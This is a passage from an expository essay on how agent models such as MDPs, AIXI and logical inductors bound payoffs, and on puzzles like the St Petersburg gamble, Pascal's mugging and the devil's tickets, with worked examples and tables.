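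Rewards would still be bounded without the explicit bound, since each perception includes a reward and there are only finitely many perceptions. AIXI could see a cheque for any amount, given enough time to read the digits. But if the reward at each step depends on the size of the cheque, infinitely many amounts must bring the same reward. Paying the prize in installments doesn't make the total discounted reward unbounded either, because the discount weights have a finite sum. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes nearly the same assumptions and notes that they guarantee an optimal policy in every environment.

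### General utility functions and histories that end

Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI have any continuous utility function on histories, instead of a discounted sum of rewards. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop making predictions, so the probabilities it assigns to what comes next can sum to less than one. If we treat the missing probability as a chance of death, the utility function must also assign values to finite histories. If we treat it as ignorance about what comes next, the agent has a set of possible probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the missing part.

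For an agent who is ignorant in this way, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(U ≥ b) db

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's beliefs guarantee to histories worth at least b. Suppose a history is worth 4 if it begins with 1 and 2 if it begins with 0. The agent gives each beginning a probability of 1/4, and the other half is missing. Every history is worth at least 2, so the levels from 0 to 2 contribute 2. Only a probability of 1/4 is guaranteed to histories worth more than that, so the levels from 2 to 4 contribute 0.5. The total is 2.5, which is what the agent would expect if all the missing probability went to the histories worth 2. When utility is bounded, the integral always equals the lowest expected utility in the set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses may all be false, also evaluates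 choices by their worst case.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a one-half chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 2^-t. They calculate the values under the death interpretation and observe that the Choquet integral is higher for action 2. By my calculation, the integral for action 2 is 4/3.

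| Policy | Missing probability means death | Missing probability means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the missing probability means death, the cautious policy is better. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives a reward of 1 at every step because 1 is the lowest possible reward, so the risky policy is better. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give 0 at every step and the two interpretations would lead to the same result. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death, but they also admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

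Neither interpretation limits payoffs. The Choquet integral of an unbounded utility function can be infinite, like an ordinary expected value. The limit comes from continuity, which Wyeth and Hutter require of the utility function so that an optimal policy exists. Without it, an agent that receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for acting at step t may wait forever, because the reward always increases with delay. Discounting makes that utility function continuous and removes the problem. With a weight of 0.9^t, for instance, the best time to act is step 4.

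### Why continuity implies a bound

The following derivation shows that a continuous utility function must be bounded if there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions.

1. Suppose utility has no upper limit. The first step of a history can go in only finitely many ways. If utility had an upper limit after each of them, the largest of these limits would apply to every history. So there is some first step after which utility still has no upper limit.
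2. By the same reasoning, some second step can follow it that also leaves utility without an upper limit, and so on. These steps form an infinite history x, and utility has no upper limit among the histories that share any given beginning of x.
3. By continuity, all histories that share a long enough beginning of x have a utility within 1 of U(x). This contradicts step 2.

The same argument rules out a utility function with no lower limit. It also works if histories can end, because the possibility of ending at a given point adds only one more finite value.

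The St Petersburg payoff fails this test at the endless run of tails. Among the histories that begin with n tails, some pay 2^(n+1), others 2^(n+2), and so on without limit, so no finite value for the endless run can be close to all of them, however large n is. The endless run has probability 0, but the payoff is still discontinuous there, so it can't be the utility function of Wyeth and Hutter's agent. A capped version can be. If no prize exceeds 2^20 and the endless run also pays 2^20, the payoff is continuous and the gamble is worth 21.

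Requiring a continuous utility function excludes some problems with bounded payoffs as well as those with unbounded payoffs. Demski's agent with the button has only two possible utilities, but her utility function is discontinuous, so she doesn't fit the model.

De Blanc makes almost the opposite assumptions. His agent's perceptions can come from any set of whole numbers, including an infinite one. If the set is infinite, the first step of the derivation fails, because utility could equal the first number the agent perceives, and that function is continuous and has no upper limit. He requires only that a program can find finite beginnings that guarantee as much utility as we like, so utility needn't be continuous or computable. The St Petersburg payoff meets this condition, since seeing the first heads on toss k guarantees 2^k. If there are finitely many actions and perceptions, no utility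 function satisfies both his assumption and Wyeth and Hutter's.

### Logical induction

A logical inductor revises its probabilities for mathematical claims as it proves more theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) also defines its expected value for an unknown quantity, such as the output of a program that takes a long time to run. The quantity must provably lie between 0 and 1. To estimate X with precision k, the inductor averages k probabilities:

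[P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + P(X > 2/k) + … + P(X > (k−1)/k)] / k

With k = 4 and probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.6. The inductor increases k every day, and its estimates converge.

An average of probabilities always lies between 0 and 1, even if the probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This matters because the inductor's probabilities may not yet reflect that X has only one value. If the inductor instead divided the line into intervals and added up their probability-weighted values, it might give several intervals a high probability and get a total above 1.

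According to the paper, the definition extends easily to any bounded quantity, though the notation gets cumbersome. Unbounded quantities are harder. An inductor that considers only values up to 2^n would estimate the St Petersburg prize at n + 1, even with perfect probabilities, and the estimate would grow without limit as n increased. Its early mistakes would also matter more as the range of values grew. If all its probabilities are off by at most 0.01, its estimate of a quantity between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.01, but its estimate of a quantity between 0 and a billion could be off by 10 million.

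### Alexander's argument against real-valued rewards

The models so far measure rewards and utilities with real numbers, so none can include an infinite reward, even those that allow rewards with no upper limit. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that traditional reinforcement learning probably won't produce artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent should be able to attempt tasks whose rewards real numbers can't represent.

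Suppose each song in an endless series is significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song is significantly more beautiful than all of them. Alexander counts one reward as significantly larger than another if it is larger by at least some fixed amount, such as 1. If real-number rewards reflect these differences in beauty, the rewards for the series eventually exceed the reward for the best song. This is because of the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which says that adding a positive number to itself enough times exceeds any given number.

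Because people may doubt that beauty works this way, Alexander also describes an agent that is rewarded for writing down strong mathematical theories. It can start with the standard axioms of arithmetic and keep adding an axiom stating that the previous theory is consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the last, and another theory proves that all of them together are consistent. Alexander accepts that the task is contrived but notes that computer scientists also use contrived programs to prove general limits on what computers can do.

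Alexander's argument depends on requiring each better song to be worth at least a fixed amount more than the last. Without that requirement, real numbers can represent the order of the songs, for example with rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the series and 1 for the best song. Alexander acknowledges this but objects that the differences become so tiny that small measurement errors eventually hide them. That is a practical problem for a learning agent, but other number systems don't solve it, because an agent with m bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^m rewards, whatever kind of number they are. An agent with bounded utility can also reject the requirement, just as someone can always want another day in Heaven while valuing each extra day less than the one before.

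Another reply is that a large finite reward can stand in for an infinite one. Alexander answers with an example in which a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise nothing. If designers replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent switches to red after press 2^20, because the next blue reward is 1,048,576 presses away and pressing red that many times would give more. With infinite rewards, it should keep pressing blue. With the finite reward and a discount factor of 0.99, it would switch after press 1,024. Designers could make the blue reward grow with the waiting time, but Alexander thinks this amounts to writing the correct choice into the reward, which they can't do in complicated environments.

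The example shows that no fixed finite reward can replace an infinite one in every environment, but not that any real task has infinite rewards. Alexander's most practical case is a robot surgeon that should put avoiding a patient's death above everything else. But human surgeons often operate to relieve pain, despite a small risk of death.

If a designer does want such a surgeon, vectors of real numbers can represent its preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Two numbers are enough here, as with the aquarium and the park, and ordinary rewards only break ties. The surgeon would therefore choose a 1.9 percent risk of death over a 2 percent risk, even if the safer operation left the patient in pain for life.

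Alexander considers several richer number systems. One, the formal Laurent series, adds a positive number ε that is smaller than every positive real number. Successive songs could then have rewards of ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and the best song a reward of 1. Alexander thinks this would work for the surgeon but not for every task, since mathematical theories need a more complicated hierarchy. He considers the surreal numbers the most promising but not practical. He also suggests telling the agent which outcomes are better without using numbers. That avoids his problem, but a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine how the agent should choose between gambles.

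Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* applies the same idea to measuring intelligence. In one version of a standard measure, certain agents all score 0 even though some outperform others in a sense. The problem disappears when the scores are hyperreal numbers.

Richer numbers would also bring back a puzzle that bounded rewards exclude. Suppose a gamble gives the agent the song worth 2^k · ε with probability 2^-k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expected reward is ε + ε + ε + …, which is larger than any multiple of ε but smaller than every positive real number. No formal Laurent series has that value. This is the St Petersburg gamble, even though every prize is worth less than the best song. An agent who accepts Alexander's fixed gaps therefore needs another way to exclude or evaluate such gambles.

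### The assumptions compared

| Model | Assumption that limits payoffs | Puzzles it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process with bounded rewards | Rewards of at most r and a discount factor below 1 | St Petersburg gamble, McGee's Dutch book, Eve's apple |
| Markov decision process with unbounded rewards, as in Toda | Discounting outweighs the average growth of rewards | St Petersburg gamble, but not every gamble with unlimited payoffs |
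| AIXI | Finitely many rewards, and either a finite lifetime or discount weights with a finite sum | De Blanc's infinite and undefined expected utilities |
| Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI | Continuous utility, with finitely many actions and perceptions | St Petersburg gamble, endless waiting for 1 − 1/t, Demski's button |
| Logical induction | Every quantity lies between fixed limits | Estimates of the St Petersburg prize that grow forever |
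| Any model with a single real number as its reward | No reward is infinitely larger than another | Pascal's Wager with an infinite reward, Alexander's songs |
| Two-state process with any utility function on histories | None | None |

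## Do very large finite payoffs cause the same problems in a finite model?

Standard agent models can allow enormous payoffs. Most programs store quantities like rewards as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which can exceed 10^308. If every payoff must fit in this format and every gamble has finitely many outcomes, the agent can compare any two gambles by their expected utilities. But a tiny chance of a huge payoff can still decide what she does, and the largest payoff her model allows can affect her choice more than anything she has observed.

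### A St Petersburg game that stops

A St Petersburg game that stops after N tosses, and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then, has an expected value of exactly N. A modeler might choose N = 40 because 2^40 is about a trillion, or N = 1,023 because 2^1023 is the largest power of two that a 64-bit floating-point number can hold.

| | N = 40 | N = 1,023 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest prize | 1.1 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^307 |
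| Expected utility | 40 | 1,023 |
| Chance of a prize above the expected utility | 1 in 32 | 1 in 512 |
| Decision if the game costs 100 | Decline | Play |

The two games differ only if the first 40 tosses all land tails, which has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion. If the modeler chose the cutoff to suit a number format, the agent plays or declines for a reason unrelated to the coin or the bank.

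A cutoff can also reflect evidence. If q_n is the probability that the bank would pay a prize won on toss n, the game is worth q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N. Suppose the agent is certain the bank can pay any prize won in the first 40 tosses, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance it can pay for all 1,023. The game is then worth 40.000983, so its value depends far more on her evidence about the bank than on the number format.

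This no longer works if the prizes are 4^k. The format can hold these up to toss 511, and a game that stops there has an expected value of about 1.3 × 10^154, half of it from the last toss. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the bank can pay for all 511 tosses, that chance adds about 10^148 to the expected value, compared with 2.2 trillion from the first 40 tosses. The later tosses would be negligible only if the agent gave that chance a probability well below 10^-142.

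The format doesn't reliably prevent infinite values either. If a program keeps adding terms for the ordinary game after toss 1,023, the next prize is too large to store, so the computer records it as infinity and the total becomes infinite. From toss 1,075 on, the computer also rounds the probability to zero. Infinity times zero is undefined, so the total becomes "not a number".

Truncation removes the guaranteed loss in the story of Lin, who spends $50 on a trip to swap St Petersburg tickets for a $100 bonus and learns at the door what the other ticket pays. If both games stop after 1,023 tosses, her own ticket has an expected value of $1,023. She trades only if the other ticket pays at least $1,024, which has a probability of 1/512. Otherwise, she keeps her ticket and is out $50. The trip is still a good bet by expected value, because the chance to trade is worth about $1,012 to her.

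### Pascal's mugging

A single large payoff is enough to cause problems. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal answers that he would trust such a large promise much less, since the mugger probably doesn't have the money.

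The mugger then claims to have magical powers to produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet.

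| Act | Mugger keeps his promise (10^-16) | Mugger doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the wallet | 10^18 − 1 | −1 | 99 |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pascal hands over his wallet even though the table has only two states and no infinite payoffs, and 10^18 fits easily in a 64-bit number. His utility doesn't need to be unbounded either. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a very high upper bound is enough to cause the problem.

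Pascal may be wrong to give every promise the same probability, after sensibly doubting the larger sum of money. If he instead gave a promise of n days a probability of 0.1/n, every promise would have an expected value of a tenth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. But he would need a reason to lower the probability that quickly as n grows.

The usual proposal for keeping huge payoffs from dominating expected utility is to penalize complexity, since a universal prior gives less weight to hypotheses with longer programs. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Pascal's Mugging* that this isn't enough. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our simulated universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. For scale, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger, but a short program can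 compute it.

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), explains that Bostrom's numbers are too small to make this point, because an agent can reasonably give a random stranger less than a 10^-18 chance of having such powers. The table shows how long the program for the stranger's story must be to keep the expected number of lives at one or less.

| Lives at stake | Program length needed |
|---|---|
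| 10^18 | 60 bits |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 bits |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

A full description of the stranger, his powers and his home universe might well take more than 332 bits, but it wouldn't take a googol bits. A 64-bit floating-point number can't store a googolplex, so a model that uses this format excludes Yudkowsky's version. But if an agent weights programs by 2^-length, any program shorter than 1,023 bits (about 128 bytes) that yields the largest payoff the format can store still contributes more than 1 to the expected utility.

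Some readers of the 2007 post replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the possibilities cancel out. They would have to cancel very precisely, because with 10^18 days at stake, Pascal should pay if paying makes the reward more likely by just over 10^-18. Other readers thought a stranger's claim must raise the probability by at least that much, while their opponents pointed out that a mugger has an obvious reason to lie.

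A comment on *tactics against antipascal mugging* notes that an agent can always just pay a mugger when the stakes are finite. That answer may be unpopular, but the agent can't get any answer from an expected utility that diverges.

### The devil's tickets

Pascal's deal looks absurd from the start, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar gamble through trades that each look sensible. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues with trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

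| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

After 50,000 trades you die that night, as you should have expected. Yet every trade multiplied your expected number of years by 9.99. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for evaluating gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

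- **Recklessness.** For any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite payoff such that this chance of getting it is better than the sure one.
- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

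If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always make up for a slight drop in probability with a larger payoff. Finitely many slight drops lead from certainty to any positive probability. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless. The argument uses only finite payoffs and finitely many trades, and it doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent who does maximize it is timid if her utility has an upper limit and reckless otherwise.

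By this definition, any model with a largest payoff makes the agent timid. If payoffs can't exceed 10^308 years, she makes 308 trades, refuses the next one and has a 73 percent chance of collecting. If the devil instead halves the probability each time, she still makes 308 trades, because each one multiplies her expected years by five, but her chance of collecting falls to about 2 × 10^-93. A timid agent with a high enough limit will therefore still accept almost any long shot.

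*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool people can put aside when values are huge. People do this all the time, but they need some way to tell when values are too large for the tool. Yudkowsky's original worry was about an AI that calculates expected utilities and has no sense of when to stop, so its designers would have to give it a rule.

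### A low ceiling on utility

The simplest rule is to bound utility at a level low enough to affect ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent values n years of happy life at n/(n + 1,000), so that 1,000 years are worth half the upper bound of 1. The devil's tickets then have these values.

| Years | Utility | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.5000 | 0.9970 | 0.4985 |
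| 100,000 | 0.9901 | 0.9950 | 0.9852 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 | 0.9930 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9930 | 0.9929 |

She stops trading at a million years. She won't accept another 0.1 percent risk for any number of extra years, because a million years has a utility of 0.999001, and a 0.999 chance of anything better is worth less than 0.999. She also turns down Bostrom's mugger, because his promise adds at most 10^-16 to her expected utility, while a happy day adds two or three millionths.

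But near the ceiling, even vast improvements add almost no utility. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent prefers the first toss, to avoid a one-half chance of an extra second of misery.

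They also describe a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can change the raffle so that 99 percent of wins save ten times as many lives and the other 1 percent save one life fewer. After 1,000 changes, with the same 1 percent of wins losing a life each time, the raffle offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and the other wins save nobody. Timid theories sometimes have to deny that the final raffle is better than the original, even though each change seems like an obvious improvement.

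If the bound applies to the whole world's value, the value of an act also depends on distant events. Suppose a universe with n good lives has a utility of n/(n + 10^12). Adding 800 million good lives raises its utility by about 0.0008 if there are 10 billion others, but by only 8 × 10^-20 if distant galaxies contain another 10^20. A defender can reply that this shrinks the value of all our options alike. That reply works as long as the agent knows what the distant galaxies contain.

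If she doesn't know, tiny probabilities can again determine her choice. Suppose she gives the empty galaxies a probability of one in a million. She would rather add one good life if the galaxies are empty than 800 million if they are full, because the single life adds about 10^-18 to her expected utility and the 800 million add less than 10^-19. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A bounded agent there may choose an act that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, over one that helps everyone alive.

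Defenders of a bound can say that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10^80 years. Beckstead and Thomas allow the same defense for recklessness, since people can't really imagine such large payoffs. But this reply isn't enough for the galaxies example, because the choice there is between helping one person and helping 800 million. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that badness has a limit, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

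### Ignoring small probabilities

Another rule is to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. Monton calls it Nicolausian discounting.

An agent that ignores outcomes with a probability below one in 100,000 gives Bostrom's mugger nothing and values the truncated St Petersburg game at 16, whether the game stops after 40 tosses or 1,023. The threshold falls between toss 16, where the probability of the first heads is about one in 66,000, and toss 17, where it is about one in 131,000.

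But the result depends on how she divides up the outcomes. If she treats "heads comes after toss 16" as a single outcome, its probability is about one in 66,000, so she has to count it, and the game is again worth 40 or 1,023. If she divides outcomes too finely, she can end up ignoring even likely benefits. Beckstead and Thomas consider a one-half chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so an agent who lists them separately ignores them all.

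They therefore suggest an improved version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. A payoff is extreme if the probability of getting at least that much, or at most that much, is below the threshold. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the St Petersburg game is worth about 17 however the agent groups the tosses.

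The threshold still leads to strange choices when probabilities are near it. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is barely below the threshold and the second barely above it. An agent with unbounded utility also accepts any long shot just above the threshold. The devil could talk her into 11,507 trades, leaving her with a one-in-100,000 chance of 10^11,507 years.

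*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to save discounting by applying it to small changes in probability as well as to small probabilities. The agent would then need to keep track of the changes she has ignored, because 693 successive drops of 0.1 percent halve a ticket's chance of working.

Kosonen discusses several versions of discounting and considers money pumps a difficult challenge for all who discount. A money pump is a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. To see how one can arise, suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in 100,000. She prefers a one-in-50,000 chance of saving a million lives (call it L) to saving one life for certain. But she prefers a 10 percent chance of saving one life to a 10 percent chance of getting L, because the chance of saving the million is then one in 500,000, which she ignores.

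If she starts with the 10 percent chance of L, she will pay a small fee to replace L with the single life. If the 10 percent event happens, she will pay again to swap the life back for L. If it doesn't, she gets nothing, as she would have without the trade, but she has still paid the first fee. In both cases she would have been better off keeping what she had. This loss requires only two trades and finitely many outcomes, so it can occur in a finite model. She could avoid it by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but then she would sometimes have to act against her preferences at the time.

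### Making large influence improbable

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. Most people can't be in a unique position to affect an enormous number of others. Suppose that at most ten people can be responsible for the fate of the same X people, and that at most ten such decisions can settle any one person's fate. Then a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for X people. The expected number of people she affects in this way is at most 100, however large X is, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

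This leverage penalty isn't enough on its own, because saving an expected 100 lives would still be worth five dollars. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky favors combining it with a penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to describe, the expected number of lives saved falls from 100 to about 10^-98.

The title refers to someone who applies the leverage penalty so strictly that evidence can't change her mind. The mugger tears open the sky and shows her the controls of his simulation, but she still doesn't believe he can save a googolplex of people. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, she would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. At a million bits per second, her eyes provide about 2.5 × 10^15 in eighty years. She would also have to reject simple equations that explained all the data on dark energy if they implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

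Yudkowsky replies that she can act sensibly without believing the mugger. Under Hanson's penalty, evidence that is a million times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying multiplies the expected value of his offer by a million, whatever number he names. With strong enough evidence, she should pay while remaining almost certain that he is lying, which Yudkowsky finds an odd state of mind.

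The penalty causes less trouble for stakes the size of the visible universe. He estimates that if humanity's future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, the prior probability of being among the 100 billion people who determine it is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and her eyes provide far more than this in a second.

Christiano's objection about huge universes full of people making ordinary decisions still applies. A comment on *tactics against antipascal mugging* raises another problem. The mugger could threaten to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3, and a penalty based on the number of people wouldn't apply. The agent could penalize large payoffs of every kind, but her beliefs about the world would then depend on what she values.

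Yudkowsky also considered a penalty for hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. It would make the mugger's simulations improbable, but it would also favor the view that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation.

### Cosmically and mathematically large stakes

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised the question of large finite payoffs in an online exchange with Christiano about Christiano's theorems on unbounded utility. Soares calls numbers like 10^100 cosmically large and numbers like 3↑↑↑3 mathematically large. He thinks the dispute over unbounded utility is really about whether utilities can be mathematically large. A bound would in effect limit them to cosmically large values, and so would a 64-bit number format.

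Soares asks why mathematically large possibilities shouldn't dominate our decisions. His tentative answer is that we should doubt that any act is more likely than another to help 3↑↑↑3 people until we have a convincing account of how the universe got so large and how our choice came to matter so much. He doesn't think the reason is certainty that the universe is small, or a limit on utility at the scale of the cosmos.

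Christiano thinks the problem arises from possibilities that aren't very unlikely. He roughly estimates a 5 percent chance that future civilizations could compute with almost no energy and support more than 10^100 times as many lives. He also gives a 5 percent chance that every possible set of physical constants is real. Such possibilities can be true together, and each combination raises the stakes by more than it lowers the probability.

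Suppose an agent considers two independent assumptions like these, each of which has a 5 percent chance of being true and would multiply the population by 10^100. If her model caps the population at 10^100 times the current estimate, the cases where exactly one assumption is true contribute about 38 times as much expected value as the case where both are. If the cap is 10^200 times the current estimate, the case where both are true contributes more than 10^98 times as much as the others. The cap therefore determines which future she plans for, much as N determined the value of the St Petersburg game.

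Christiano would solve this by caring much less about scale. If one universe has 10^20 people and an equally simple one has 10^30, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or hardly any more, but not ten billion times as much. That means caring less about each life in a large universe, which Soares finds counterintuitive. Christiano also thinks that if utilities are large but bounded, the best way to pursue a huge payoff is probably to keep our options open, learn what is going on and stay sane.

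Soares isn't convinced that our beliefs diverge. He allows that a factor of 10^1000 may be possible but expects physics to limit how large the numbers can get, and he sets aside regions that our actions can't affect. He considers bounded utility a good guess, but not yet an explanation. His appeal to physics would justify a cutoff, just as evidence about the bank's funds would, but a cutoff high enough to allow 10^1000 wouldn't rule out a mugging.

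### What truncation removes

A finite sum has the same total in whatever order we add its terms, so truncation removes every puzzle that depends on an endless sum. It also guarantees a best possible outcome, and no available gamble is better than that outcome. Beckstead and Thomas show that if making an outcome better never makes a gamble worse, any reckless theory allows an infinite gamble that is better than each of its own outcomes. If the gamble stops after N prizes, their argument no longer shows that it is better than the last prize. The muggings and the devil's trades remain in a finite model because each uses only finitely many outcomes.

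| Puzzle | What happens in a truncated model | Does the problem remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite value of the St Petersburg gamble | The gamble is worth N | No |
| Order-dependent value of the Pasadena game | The game has one value, 0.68 if it stops after 40 tosses | No |
| A gamble better than all its own outcomes | The largest prize is better than the St Petersburg gamble | No |
| McGee's Dutch book | The last bet can win, so the loss is no longer certain | No |
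| Lin's certain loss | She loses $50 with a probability of 511/512 | As a long shot |
| Infinite expected utility under a universal prior | The total is finite but depends heavily on the longest program allowed | As sensitivity to the cutoff |
| Choosing where the model stops | The St Petersburg game is worth 40 or 1,023, and with prizes of 4^k the difference is vast | Yes |
| Pascal's mugging | The agent pays if the largest payoff times its probability exceeds the price | Yes |
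| The devil's tickets | The agent trades until the payoffs approach the model's limit | Yes |

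## What goes wrong when the true state is missing from the model?

People who truncate a model leave out some states deliberately, but every model of a real decision also leaves out states by accident, because nobody can list all the ways the world might be. Leaving out a very unlikely state can't do much harm if utility is bounded, but if utility is unbounded, the harm depends on payoffs the agent may never have considered.

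### Savage's small worlds

Savage intended his theory for small worlds, which he explained with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, an agent is in a small world if she can always look before she leaps, and in a large world if she can't cross some bridges until she comes to them. Savage worried that a small world might conflict with a more detailed one, even if the agent's preferences in the small world were perfectly consistent.

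This can happen because outcomes in a small world contain hidden uncertainty. Suppose the walker with the umbrella, who gives rain a probability of 0.6, considers bets on the weather that pay in tickets to an outdoor concert that day. A ticket is worth 1 to her if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. A bet that pays r tickets if it rains and d tickets if it doesn't is therefore worth 0.6r + 1.2d.

If the model lists only the number of tickets as the outcome, she seems to think that dry weather is twice as likely as rain. Her choices among these bets are consistent, so the mistake can't be detected from them. But if she used that 1/3 probability of rain to decide about the umbrella, leaving it at home would seem to be worth 6.67 and taking it 5. With her actual probability, leaving it is worth only 4.

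### When is it harmless to merge states?

As with any partition, the right value for a cell is a weighted average. Merging several states into one cell C changes no decision if this average is right for every act A:

U(A, C) = P(s₁ | C) · U(A, s₁) + P(s₂ | C) · U(A, s₂) + …

where P(s₁ | C) is the probability of the first state given that one of the states in the cell is actual. If the act affects these probabilities, the agent should use the probabilities given that act. An error in the cell's value also does no harm if it is the same for every act.

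Getting the value right for one act isn't enough. Suppose we divide rain into drizzle and storms, the walker's umbrella is useless in a storm, and she can also stay at home.

| Act | Drizzle (0.5) | Storm (0.1) | No rain (0.4) | Correct value for "rain" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Leave it at home | 2 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Don't go for a walk | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

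Her original table valued "rain" at 5 with the umbrella and 0 without it. The 0 is right, but the 5 should be 4. With the original table she takes the umbrella and goes out, but with the finer one she stays at home.

An agent can avoid averaging by using finer cells. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a rich partition. In a rich partition, once the agent knows which cell is actual, learning more about how outcomes depend on her acts never changes any act's value.

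In *Decision Problems*, Joyce (1999) combines the frameworks of Savage and Jeffrey. He keeps acts, states and outcomes separate but treats them all as propositions. A merged cell then joins its states with "or", as in Jeffrey's theory. The forum post *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes that Joyce's version of causal decision theory gives the same answer however we divide up the states, while Lewis's version requires a suitable partition. The post adds that Joyce still discusses a problem about small and large worlds. This makes sense, because a theory can give the right rule for averaging without supplying the numbers to average. If the walker has never thought about storms, she can't use the rule to discover that 5 should be 4.

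Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions on beliefs and preferences that make a limited model adequate for a decision. The conditions separate the propositions the agent is aware of from those she is unaware of. She would have trouble checking the conditions herself, because she would need to compare the two groups and her model contains only the first.

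People may also change their probabilities when someone describes the same states in more detail. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) models this by giving each event a weight, which the agent divides by the total weight of the listed events to get a probability. Suppose "damage to the house" has weight 0.3 and "no damage" has 0.7. If "fire" and "flood" have weights of 0.2 each, listing them in place of "damage to the house" raises the total weight to 1.1, and the probability of damage rises from 0.3 to about 0.36. The shorter list leaves out no states, but the agent may still pay more for insurance when she sees the longer one.

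### A cell called "something else"

An agent who suspects that her list of states is incomplete can add a cell called "something else". Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.001. Someone offers her a contract for a fee of 0.02 that pays nothing in the states she has listed. Unknown to her, it pays the prize from a St Petersburg gamble in the "something else" cell.

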